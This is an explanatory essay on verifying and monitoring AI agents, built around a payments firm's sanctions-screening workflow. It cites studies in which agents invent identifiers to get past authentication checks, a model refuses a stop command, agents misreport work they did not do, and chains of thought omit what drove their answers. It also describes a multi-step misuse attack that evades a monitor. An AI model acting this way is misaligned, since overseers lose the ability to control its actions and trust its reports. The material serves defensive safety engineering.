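Suppose that a firm tests a system and sees no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The chance of *n* independent clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 200 clean runs, the firm can put the failure rate below about 1.5%. To claim less than one failure in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 clean runs.

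The rule doesn't hold when inputs are repeated. If the firm runs 20 applications ten times each, it has 200 runs but only 20 applications. If the system always succeeds or always fails on a given application, the other nine runs add nothing, and the bound for new applications is about 14%. With a fully deterministic system and unchanging tools, a thousand runs of one application amount to a single observation. Li and colleagues account for this in the uncertainty of their scores by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together.

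The rule also fails when the test inputs differ from the inputs the system receives in use, when the system changes during testing, or when the check misses some failures. If developers fix each failure and rerun the same tests until all of them pass, the final set of passes is not an independent sample.

A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate on rare cases. Of 200 applications drawn at random, perhaps two come from companies on a sanctions list. If the system catches both, the chance that it misses the next one could be as high as 78% at the same confidence, because (1 − 0.78)² is about 0.05. The firm would do better to collect or construct several hundred listed companies and test those. It can send them straight to the screening step in the fixed workflow, but in the loop it has to run the whole agent, because the agent may never call the screening tool.

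### Re-running a case and replaying its log

After a failure, an investigator can replay the log or re-run the case by sending the original input to the live system again. The new run may succeed, which shows only that the failure does not happen every time. Exact repetition is possible in principle, but according to *DiFR* it requires the same model, serving software and processor type, along with batch-invariant routines. The tools must also return the same results.

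Software replays a log by feeding the recorded model replies and tool results back to the code in their original order, without calling the model or the tools. The code then takes the same steps, so a programmer can watch the fault occur again and test a fix. This works for both agent loops and fixed workflows if the log contains every reply and result, along with any other input that changes between runs, such as the time.

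A replay cannot show whether the model would make the same choice again, and it is of limited use for working out what would have happened under different conditions. If the registry wrongly listed a company as active, the investigator can correct that record in the workflow and let the code continue, and it will escalate at decision 1. In the loop, every later model reply was based on the wrong record, so the investigator has to run the live model on the corrected one and may get a different answer each time.

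### After a model update

Version pinning means fixing the exact version of each component, including the model, instructions, tool definitions and surrounding code. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) uses the word "reliability" only for repeated attempts under pinned conditions. In the paper's own comparison of two agents, the records of the main test include the agents' product names but lack complete information on software versions and model settings, so nobody could recreate the systems from those records alone.

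Pinning a model version keeps earlier test results relevant for as long as the provider offers that version, but it does not control how the server batches requests or what a public register contains. Once the provider withdraws the old model, the firm has to move to another, and its clean runs with the old one no longer count towards the rule of three. Regulated firms may also have to follow formal change-control rules before switching.

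Developers can rebuild some of the lost evidence with a regression suite, a stored set of cases that they run again after each change. In the fixed workflow, tests that use prepared model replies remain valid because the code has not changed. The firm has to repeat only the tests of the reading step, on the few hundred share registers whose owners it already knows, and confirm that the code can still parse the new model's replies. In the loop, a new model may choose different tools in a different order, so the firm must measure both the results and the range of paths again.

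The average score on the suite can stay the same after an update even if the new model reliably solves 20 tasks that the old one did not, because it may no longer reliably solve 20 others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that changes cancelled out in this way even between repeated runs of the same agent. The average change was at most 0.03 for every model, while scores on some individual tasks varied widely. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Developers therefore need to run both models several times on each case and compare the results case by case to separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation.

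Small test suites can also miss a real decline in reliability. If an update raised the failure rate from 1% to 2%, 100 independent cases, each run once, would still have a 13% chance of showing no failures.

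## What can be proved about a workflow graph and about an agent loop

A system may fail on its next run however many test runs it has passed. A proof can rule out a failure, but only if the system's design makes that failure impossible. For the check on new business customers, a firm would want to prove that the system never approves an application without a sanctions screen.

### Searching every path of the fixed workflow

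A finite state machine lists the states a system can be in and the moves it can make between them. The fixed check has six states: four steps (registry lookup, sanctions screening, document reading and risk score) and two endings (approval and escalation). Each step can lead to escalation or to the next step, with approval following the risk score. That makes eight moves, one for each branch outcome in the code.

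The machine leaves out the data, including what the documents say. At the document-reading step, the extracted names either match the application or differ from it, and the machine allows either outcome on any run. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats routing decisions in the same way. The list of outcomes has to be complete. If the language model might return text that the code can't parse, the machine needs a third outcome and a move for it.

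A model checker is a program that searches all the states such a machine can reach. (The "model" in its name is the state machine, not the language model.) To check the property, it has to remember whether the screening has run, so it searches pairs that combine a step with that fact:

```
registry lookup, not screened      ->  sanctions screening, not screened

escalation, not screened
sanctions screening, not screened  ->  document reading, screened

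escalation, screened
document reading, screened         ->  risk score, screened

escalation, screened
risk score, screened               ->  approval, screened

escalation, screened
```

The search stops when it finds no new pairs. By then it has reached seven of the twelve possible pairs. "Approval, not screened" is not among them, so no run can approve an unscreened application. Because the search allowed every outcome at every step, the result holds for any applicant and any language model, and a firm that switches models doesn't have to repeat the proof.

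The number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of paths. Twenty independent decisions in a row create more than a million paths, but a checker that tracks one yes/no fact needs to visit only about 40 pairs. If the workflow could repeat the document-reading step to ask for a better copy, the number of paths would be unlimited, but the number of pairs would stay the same.

Suppose a programmer later adds a shortcut that sends companies the firm checked within the past year straight from the registry lookup to the risk score. The checker now reaches "risk score, not screened" and then "approval, not screened". It reports the path that led there (registry lookup, risk score, approval) as a counterexample. The programmer can turn this into a test by submitting a returning customer with a low risk score. Ordinary tests could reach 100% branch coverage and still miss the fault, because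 a returning customer with a high score also takes the new branch but ends in escalation.

In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built a tool that runs this kind of search on workflows from four agent frameworks. It extracts the graph of steps from the developer's code, so nobody has to write the state machine by hand. They prove that if the search finds no violation, no run that follows the graph can contain one. Some of the tool's warnings are false, though, because the search includes paths that real data would never produce, such as one on which the same company is active at one decision and dissolved at the next. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many warnings are false.

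They tried the tool on 18 of their own workflows, some with deliberate defects. In one, it found that a review step was missing after an email draft, which ten random runs had not exposed. The workflows had 5 to 12 steps each, and the tool's basic graph checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps, so speed is no obstacle. Because they planted defects in the workflows, the collection can't be used to estimate how common such defects are.

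### Workflow nets and soundness

A state machine with one current step is an awkward way to describe steps that run in parallel. Researchers who study business processes use workflow nets instead. A net has places, which can hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. A run starts with one token in an initial place and should end with one token in a final place. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst called such a net sound if it meets three conditions:

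- From every situation that a run can reach, it can still finish.
- When a token arrives in the final place, no tokens remain anywhere else.
- Every transition can happen in at least one run.

Suppose the payments firm speeds up its check by screening the company and reading its documents at the same time. The registry lookup produces two tokens, one for each task, and the risk score needs both results. If the programmer routes the screening token straight to the final place after a sanctions hit, the application ends in escalation while the document reader's token is still in the net. No second token will ever join it, so the net breaks the second condition. The programmer can fix this by making the screening step record its result and wait. A later step then collects both tokens and either escalates or moves on to the risk score.

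An algorithm can decide whether any workflow net is sound. It adds a transition that moves a token from the final place back to the initial one, then checks that every transition in the enlarged net can always happen again and that no place can accumulate tokens without limit. The original net is sound exactly when both conditions hold. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) establishes the worst-case computational complexity of deciding soundness. *Polynomial Analysis Algorithms for Free Choice Probabilistic Workflow Nets* (2016) gives the complexity of two narrower problems.

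| Problem | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Is any given workflow net sound? | Memory can grow exponentially with the size of the net (EXPSPACE-complete) |
| Is it sound, with never more than one token in a place? | Memory grows moderately, but known methods can take exponential time (PSPACE-complete) |
| The same question for a free-choice net | Time grows moderately (polynomial) |

In a free-choice net, transitions that compete for a token need exactly the same tokens, so a choice between them never depends on progress elsewhere. The repaired check is a free-choice net with only seven possible arrangements of tokens. A checker can list them all at once, so the worst cases matter little for workflows of this size.

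Faults of this kind are common in conventional business processes. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found flaws such as deadlocks in more than 20% of its examples from a reference model by the software company SAP.

For agent workflows, the first condition offers limited assurance because it requires only that a run can finish, not that it will. Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow in which a verifying agent always sent the work back to an analysing agent. The loop had no exit and cost $47,000, when a run with a limit should have cost less than $50. A soundness check would reject that design, but it would accept one in which the verifying agent may either approve the work or send it back, even if the agent never approves anything. In a conventional process, the designer usually writes the condition that ends a loop.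 Chen and colleagues point out that an agent workflow may leave this decision to a model, so the programmer has to add a separate limit.

### What checkers have found in agent workflows

Chen and colleagues collected 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as faults in a workflow's own logic. In about three quarters of those, the graph of steps looked correct, so a checker that examines only steps and arrows cannot detect the fault. For example, two parallel steps might write to the same field, so that one result silently overwrites the other.

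Their tool, APSIS, therefore adds information to the graph, such as which inputs a step requires and how a field combines simultaneous writes, and then compares the graph with a catalogue of fault patterns. On 135 faulty workflows and their repaired versions, APSIS flagged 84% of the faulty ones and 8% of the repaired ones. Using only the patterns about graph structure, it caught 50% of the faults. The frameworks' own validators accepted all 135 faulty workflows. Chen and colleagues had three language models review the workflows. The models caught 77% to 88% of the faults but raised false alarms on 49% to 67% of the repaired versions.

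The 84% may overstate APSIS's performance, because the fault patterns came from 31 reports in the same collection. APSIS also found 36 previously unknown faults in 21 public repositories, and the maintainers confirmed or fixed all of them, which is stronger evidence that the tool is useful. One of those workflows returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer, much like an approval without a screening. A clean report from APSIS means only that the tool found none of the patterns in its catalogue, so it does not prove that a workflow is correct.

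### What a proof leaves out

The proof about sanctions screening establishes that the screening step runs before any approval, but not that the screening works. If the sanctions service times out and the function returns zero hits, the checker still counts the company as screened.

The same gap exists for every step that calls a language model. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that earlier steps supply whatever each later step needs. For the business check, it could prove that risk scoring never starts before the reader has produced a list of owners. The list may still be wrong, because the proof explicitly assumes that a model call with suitable input can produce suitable output.

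A proof also applies only to the graph given to the checker, which may not match the software. In workflows built with the LangGraph framework, Xavier and colleagues' tool recognises a human reviewer by the word "human" in the step's name, so it would mistake a human approval step called "manager_approval" for a model call. They tested how well the tool extracts graphs on 27 small test cases, not on a range of real projects.

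Even an accurate graph may not match the task. The firm could approve a company that an unscreened outsider controls by contract, even though the fixed check passes every soundness test and the proof about screening remains valid.

The formal property may also fail to express what its author wanted. One of Xavier and colleagues' rules is meant to require approval for software deployments, but they define it as requiring an approval after each deployment and before the next. The automaton in their paper reports a violation only when a second deployment begins before an approval has followed the first. A workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would therefore pass, as would one that asks only after deploying.

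### The same property in the open loop

For the agent loop, the checker has to track how many calls the model has made and whether one of them was a sanctions screening. In every state, the model may call any of the six tools, approve or escalate. The checker finds a counterexample in one move: the model approves the application in its first reply. Many longer ones exist as well. The number of tool sequences that contain no screening is

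5⁰ + 5¹ + 5² + … + 5¹⁰ = (5¹¹ − 1) / 4 = 12,207,031

and the model can follow any of them with an approval. That is about one in six of the 72.6 million possible sequences.

The checker determines what the code permits, and the code permits the agent to call tools in any order. The proof therefore fails whether the agent has skipped the screening in half of its runs, in one run out of a million, or in none. A failed proof shows only that confidence in the agent has to rest on evidence other than the code, not that the agent behaves badly.

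The limit of ten calls makes the system finite, with 21 combinations of call count and screening status to search. But the system can still violate the property whatever the limit, since the model could approve an application even if the limit were zero. The limit does make it possible to prove that the loop calls the model at most eleven times and always ends if every call returns. The agent also cannot use a tool outside the six.

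If the code rejected every approval that came before a screening, the checker could prove the property for the loop too. The firm would need such a rule for each property it wanted to prove, and it can write rules only for dangers it has thought of.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods, describes the same limit. Static analysis, which examines a system without running it, can verify finite graphs that exist in advance, but not plans that an agent makes during a run in response to what it finds. Some designs, such as Anthropic's dynamic workflows, fall in between. A checker could examine each script that the model writes before the script runs, but any proof would apply only to that script.

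The survey also covers research that translates plans written in ordinary language into state machines, but the translation may be wrong. Asking a language model to judge a plan is easier but offers no formal guarantee, and the survey notes that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it.

### Probabilities learned from trajectories

Where a proof is impossible, probabilistic model checking can still calculate how likely a violation is. It does this from a Markov chain, a state machine in which each move has a probability that depends only on the current state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) outlines the procedure. The user describes the chain in the language of a checker such as PRISM and specifies the property, and the checker computes the probability of reaching the states in question.

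For an agent loop, the probabilities can come from recorded trajectories. Suppose the payments firm has logs of 200 runs and counts what happened around the sanctions screening, ignoring calls to other tools.

| State | Screening succeeds | Screening returns an error | Agent escalates | Agent approves unscreened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tried | 170 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Last attempt failed | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 25 |

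Let *q* be the probability that a run ends in an unscreened approval once an attempt has failed. The agent approves immediately in 1 case out of 25, and in 5 out of 25 it tries again, fails again and is back where it started:

*q* = 1/25 + (5/25) × *q*, so *q* = 0.05

A new run reaches that state with probability 20/200, so its overall risk is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The firm could have got the same figure by counting bad runs directly (1 in 200), because the chain comes from the same counts.

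Unlike the total, the chain shows how the risk changes during a run. It puts the risk at 5% after a failed screening, ten times the risk at the start, so the firm can see when to intervene. The firm can also use the chain to estimate the effect of a change. If the first attempt failed in half of all runs, the overall risk would rise to 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. This assumes retries work as often as before. In a real outage they would fail more often too, giving the agent more chances to approve.

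These results depend on how the firm defines the states. Suppose that in another set of 200 runs, half screen the company and then read the documents, while the other half do it in the opposite order. All 200 then approve. If the chain records only the last tool used, the document reader comes directly after the registry lookup half the time, and approval comes directly after the document reader half the time. The chain therefore gives a 25% probability of approval without screening, although no run did this. A language model receives the whole history of its run, so a chain that records only the last step can be badly wrong.

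*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes tests for this problem. Its method groups the steps in recorded runs into states, fits a chain to them, and makes two checks. The first is whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one helps to predict the next move. The second is whether the chain predicts how long successful runs take. If either check fails, users should not draw conclusions from that chain. In 15 artificial data sets whose moves depended on the last two states, the first check flagged all 15 and the second flagged none.

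The method was also accurate on runs it had not used for fitting. Across seven data sets, the predicted share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. However, a Markov chain had generated all seven, so the result doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The paper acknowledges this and leaves tests on real agent runs for later.

Rare events are also hard to estimate. In the payments firm's table, the 5% risk rests on a single approval. Without that run, the estimate would have been zero, which would be too low. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) avoids zeros by adding one to the count of every possible move. With 24 observations and four possible moves, an unscreened approval would then get a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%, even if none had been observed.

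Wang and colleagues used learned chains to predict violations by simulated household agents and by driving software that contains no language model. They calculated that estimating the probability of one kind of violation to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 recorded runs. A stronger guarantee, covering many properties at once, would take 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. They collected 30 runs for each scenario or task, and say they aimed to test whether the warnings were useful, not to certify the chains.

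In seven driving scenarios, a warning came before every violation. At the only setting without false alarms, warnings came an average of 15.84 seconds before the violation in one scenario but 0.01 seconds before it in another. Some of these warnings came early enough to be useful, but a margin of 10 percentage points is far too wide for a firm that wants fewer than one unscreened approval in 1,000.

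Even a chain learned from a very large number of runs would describe only the system that produced those runs. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross et al., 2026) separates how the environment responds to each action from how the agent chooses its actions, which together determine the chain. In the payments firm's table, the screening service's failure rate is part of the environment, while the decision to approve after a failure is the agent's. Wang and colleagues recorded their runs before deployment and did not update the chains afterwards.

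A model update can therefore make the calculation out of date without any visible error. Suppose a new model approves in 3 of 25 cases after a failed screening, escalates in only 1, and otherwise behaves as before. Then *q* rises to 0.15 and the overall risk to 1.5%, but a checker using the old chain will still report 0.5%.

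## Permissions, monitors and fallbacks around an unverified controller

The fixed check guarantees a sanctions screening before every approval because its code fixes the order of the steps. The firm can get the same guarantee from the agent loop by making the screening a condition of approval. In the original loop, the model approves an application simply by replying that it does. Suppose that approval now requires a call to a tool that consults the firm's own records first:

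```
approve(application_number):
    application = load(application_number)
    s = latest_screening(application_number)
    if s is missing or s.status != COMPLETED:    return REFUSED
    if s.names != names_on(application):         return REFUSED
    if s.hits > 0 or s.age > 24 hours:           return REFUSED
    open_account(application)
    return APPROVED
```

A precondition is a condition that a tool checks before it acts. Suppose also that only the sanctions service can write screening records, and that no other tool can open an account. An account then opens only if the tool has found a record of a completed screening, which exists only if the service ran earlier. Like the proof for the fixed check, this argument holds for every trajectory, whatever the model does. The agent can still follow any of the 12.2 million tool sequences that contain no screening, but none of them can open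 an account for a new application. The tool also refuses to open an account if the agent screened a misspelled name.

The firm could have the approval tool run the screening. Each precondition builds a small part of the fixed workflow into a tool and lets the agent choose the other steps.

The guarantee depends on the two assumptions about who can write records and open accounts. If the agent also had a general database tool, it could mark the account as open without calling the approval tool. The guarantee would also fail if the precondition accepted the model's own statement that it had screened the company. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and agents that found other unsafe routes after being blocked.

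### What a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor is separate code that checks each proposed action against rules. If an action breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it or hands over to a fallback. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing such rules for agents. The software checks a rule when a specified event occurs, such as the agent being about to take an action, a change of state or the end of the task. If the rule's condition holds, the software responds, for example by taking a prepared action or by telling the model about the violation and asking for a corrected step.

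In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a run and stop it. The monitor has access only to the steps taken so far in that run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as "treat companies with identical records alike". For a rule to be enforceable, later steps must not be able to repair a violation, because the run might end at any point. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would have no point at which to stop the run.

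Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, such as "No account opens without a screening." The rule "Every applicant eventually gets a decision" is not a safety property, because however long a run has lasted, the next step could still bring a decision. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has provided the service, but the seller may still do nothing.

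A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. It can enforce a limit of ten calls by stopping the run, but it cannot ensure a decision within two days, because time keeps passing after the run stops.

A monitor can satisfy any safety property by blocking everything, so the guarantee doesn't show that the system is useful. Code that can take its own actions can do somewhat more than Schneider's monitor. For example, the loop's code escalates an application after ten calls instead of just stopping.

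### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aircraft engineers also work with controllers (whatever chooses the next action) that are too complex to verify. They add a simple controller that they can verify, and a rule for switching to it. Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program that nobody can verify runs alongside a slow one that has been proved correct. A small piece of verified code lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then checks that they are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking an order is much easier than producing one.

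In flight, it may be impossible to tell whether a command from the complex controller is correct. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. If not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without verifying that it is correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main control software has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. While the main software is in control, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions in which the backup can keep it stable.

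*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider family of such designs, in which the unverified controller may be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, the system's only manoeuvre.

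The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brake can save it. At speed *v*, with braking deceleration *a*, a car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 44.7 metres per second (100 miles an hour) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is

44.7² / (2 × 8) ≈ 125 metres

So the monitor must take over at least 125 metres from the wall, even though the car is breaking no rule there. If it takes over too early, it interferes needlessly. The F-16 system's designers ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. During development, one pilot indicated that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false activation.

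A proof about the monitor and fallback can support claims that testing could not. Hobbs and colleagues cite a threshold in commercial aviation of one failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing would need about three billion hours without a failure to support that figure. The proof holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. It does depend on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

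### What carries over to agents

The approval tool resembles a Simplex monitor. It is short, ordinary code that a checker can verify once, and its fallback is escalation to a human reviewer. But the F-16's monitor can predict several seconds ahead because engineers know the equations of motion. No such equations describe how an applicant will respond to a message, or what a language model will do with the answer. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that typical runtime rules for agents specify what is forbidden but contain no model of the task's progress. Even in automated driving, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), runtime filters mostly check for local dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission.

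Replacing the aircraft controller with a language model also makes speed a problem. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined proposals to let language models turn spoken commands into vehicle control in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Most of the four models they tested were too slow for safe steering, and one refused an instruction to stop. The researchers also concluded that it is still unclear how a safety monitor for such a system would work.

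An agent may also have no safe fallback. Escalating a new application takes only time and a reviewer's attention. But if an agent is moving a customer to a new account and has already closed the old one, stopping leaves the customer with neither. Like the speeding car, the agent passed the last safe switching point before it broke any rule. If somebody foresees the problem, the firm could forbid closing the old account until the new one works.

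Harm can also build up from steps that are each allowed. An agent that may refund up to $500 at a time could give one customer ten refunds of $450. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives a military example. An agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and then amends the cargo list so that the free text mentions ammunition but the cargo field does not. Each call is allowed, but the marking is misused when the aircraft crosses the line.

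Kekatos and colleagues tested monitors on nine attacks of this kind and nine legitimate runs. A rule that examined one call at a time missed two thirds of the attacks and refused a third of the legitimate runs. A monitor that combined the history of the run, locations and the wording of documents made no errors at its stricter setting. The researchers also generated 400 random variations, because nine cases are few. These revealed a fault that the hand-written cases had not revealed. The monitor refused all 33 legitimate runs of one type because two parts of its code looked up the same permission under different names. After the repair, it made no errors on the variations, but all of them came from types of attack the researchers already knew.

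### Measured benefits and costs

An agent whose action is blocked still needs another way to complete its task. Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 medical evacuations with a planner that looked for the fastest option. Without a monitor to block prohibited actions, the planner delivered the patient's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of missions. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. The other 60 missions failed because no permitted facility was within reach. The planner was a fixed program with a prepared response to each kind of refusal, so a language model might recover less often.

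In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions made agents more successful in a test on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without added checks, 78% of a small model's failures were wrong changes to the database that raised no error. They added four short rules that read the database before each change and blocked forbidden ones. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks solved on all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain in task success.

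They then compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and counted it as wrong if the solution includes the blocked action. The audit also covered a fifth rule that they had considered but not adopted.

| Rule | Blocks | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage allowance correctly | 42 | 2 | 40 |
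| Respect limits on basic-economy fares (left out) | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers unchanged | 9 | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of all blocks were wrong, and nearly two thirds of the wrong ones came from the baggage rule. In one task, the agent repeated its request after every block and failed all five runs. The rules also let an action through if their own code crashed. This avoids needless blocks, but a firm that wanted a guarantee would have to block the action instead. When the researchers tried a similar approach on retail tasks whose tools already enforced the policy, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a programming error in the rules. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% on the airline tasks, but nobody has repeated that test.

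He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, found less benefit from rules alone. They ran four models on 207 tasks with and without AgentSpec-style rules. The rules reduced total violations from 305 to 212, but the task completion rate fell in nine of the twelve model-benchmark combinations.

Their own system adds a plan, which the agent writes in a restricted language before acting. A verifier checks every path through the plan. A monitor then checks each call, and when it blocks one, the agent can consult the plan for another route. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and counts tasks as completed even if the agent broke a rule.

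| Tasks | Completed: no monitor | Completed: AgentSpec | Completed: SOTERIA | Violations (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 64.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 11, 7, 0 |
| Retail orders | 53.5% | 44.7% | 90.4% | 17, 13, 0 |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 27.9% | 18.6% | 34, 30, 0 |

The zero violation counts are almost guaranteed, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. The completion rates are more informative. With a plan to fall back on, the agent completed far more airline and retail tasks, at roughly twice the cost. It completed fewer file tasks, although only 11.6% of the unmonitored runs on those tasks had succeeded without a violation.

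The plan can also cover duties that a monitor could not enforce just by blocking actions. For example, one rule in the file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and the verifier checks that every successful path through the plan includes that step. But the agent may still depart from the plan. In a separate test with a smaller model, the agent committed 12 violations on the airline tasks with verified plans alone, and none when the monitor was added.

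### Human approval as a check

Many firms rely on a person to approve an agent's important actions, which makes that person the monitor. In Sha's examples, a person is instead the unverified component. A hospital patient can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to keep the patient safe whatever he or she does. There is no proof that a human monitor works correctly, so the firm has to estimate how often the person misses errors and raises false alarms.

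Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. Hobbs and colleagues write that people initially assume machines are perfect and quickly lose trust after errors. A reviewer who sees mostly correct proposals has little reason to abandon that assumption. Suppose an agent recommends opening 1,000 accounts and 20 of those recommendations are wrong. The reviewer sees 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, six accounts are still opened wrongly.

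The firm can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by mixing cases with known errors into their work. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches 60 out of 60 planted errors probably misses fewer than 5% of real errors, provided that the planted ones resemble them and the reviewer cannot recognise the tests.

Reviewers also receive the cases that rules cannot settle. By default, Kekatos and colleagues' monitor passes doubtful calls to an operator instead of refusing them. One of the nine attacks reached the operator this way, and the researchers counted it as a success for the attacker.

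The firm can make the approval tool require a reviewer's approval before it runs, so no account opens without one. But the approval record will look the same whether the reviewer read the share register or only the agent's summary.

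## What an audit trail shows about how an answer was produced

An approval record shows that a reviewer agreed to open an account, but an auditor who later examines the file also has to establish how the firm reached that decision. The file may contain a log of the system's tool calls, their results and the verdict, and may also include a model-generated explanation of the system's actions. The auditor also needs the procedure, which sets out what the system had to do.

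In the fixed workflow, the code sets out the procedure and runs it, so the order of steps in the log matches the order in the code. The auditor can check this if the firm kept the version in use that day. The agent loop's procedure is only written in its instructions, so the auditor has to compare it with the log of each run. If the model ends a run with "Company verified and screened, no sanctions matches", but the log contains only a registry lookup and a document reading, the auditor can tell that nobody screened the company.

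### Checking the log against the procedure

Ordinary logs make part of this comparison difficult. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out that these logs record which tools an agent called and with which arguments, but not whether its actions followed policy or its messages were true. For every run, they therefore checked the agent's actions against the policy, its statements about the policy against the policy itself, the facts it reported against the tool results, and the actions it claimed against those it carried out. The message about a clean screening would fail the last of these checks.

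One study tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with four runs per task. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one violation. These violations include ignoring a customer's stated preference and leaving a question unanswered. The percentages are rough because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own, and a manual review of 131 cases found errors in the benchmark.

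Violations can be common without being serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs (83%) that had earned a perfect score on a related benchmark. Those runs were by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One common violation, found in 128 of 140 runs, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The test's protocol forbids this, but an auditor would care far more about a missing sanctions screening.

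### Whether an explanation describes the computation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's intermediate working, called its chain of thought, is not sufficient evidence by itself of the reason for a decision. They call an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that was causally important to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. A faithful explanation can still leave out most of the model's internal arithmetic.

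Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by adding something that could influence the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, the question included a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually adopted the suggestion, and would often have answered differently without it, but their explanations mentioned it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Another group examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60, but when asked about its method, it produced an explanation based on adding the digits and carrying. A chain of thought can also contain an error that doesn't affect the result, such as a wrong side length for a triangle followed by the right perimeter. The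 model must then have found the perimeter through steps it did not write down.

The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' warning that tests with planted answers can overstate unfaithfulness, and the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, which is somewhat reassuring for long checks with many steps. It also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. An explanation that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor. *Lie to Me* (2026) discusses research finding that some model families are much easier to monitor than others.

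Barez and colleagues still recommend chains of thought for communication and monitoring. An auditor can treat the text as a list of claims to check. If it mentions a sanctions screening, the auditor can confirm from the log that the screening ran and found nothing, but not that the clean result was the reason for the approval. To test that, the firm would have to resubmit the file with one change, such as an added sanctions hit or a different nationality for an owner, and compare the decisions over several runs.

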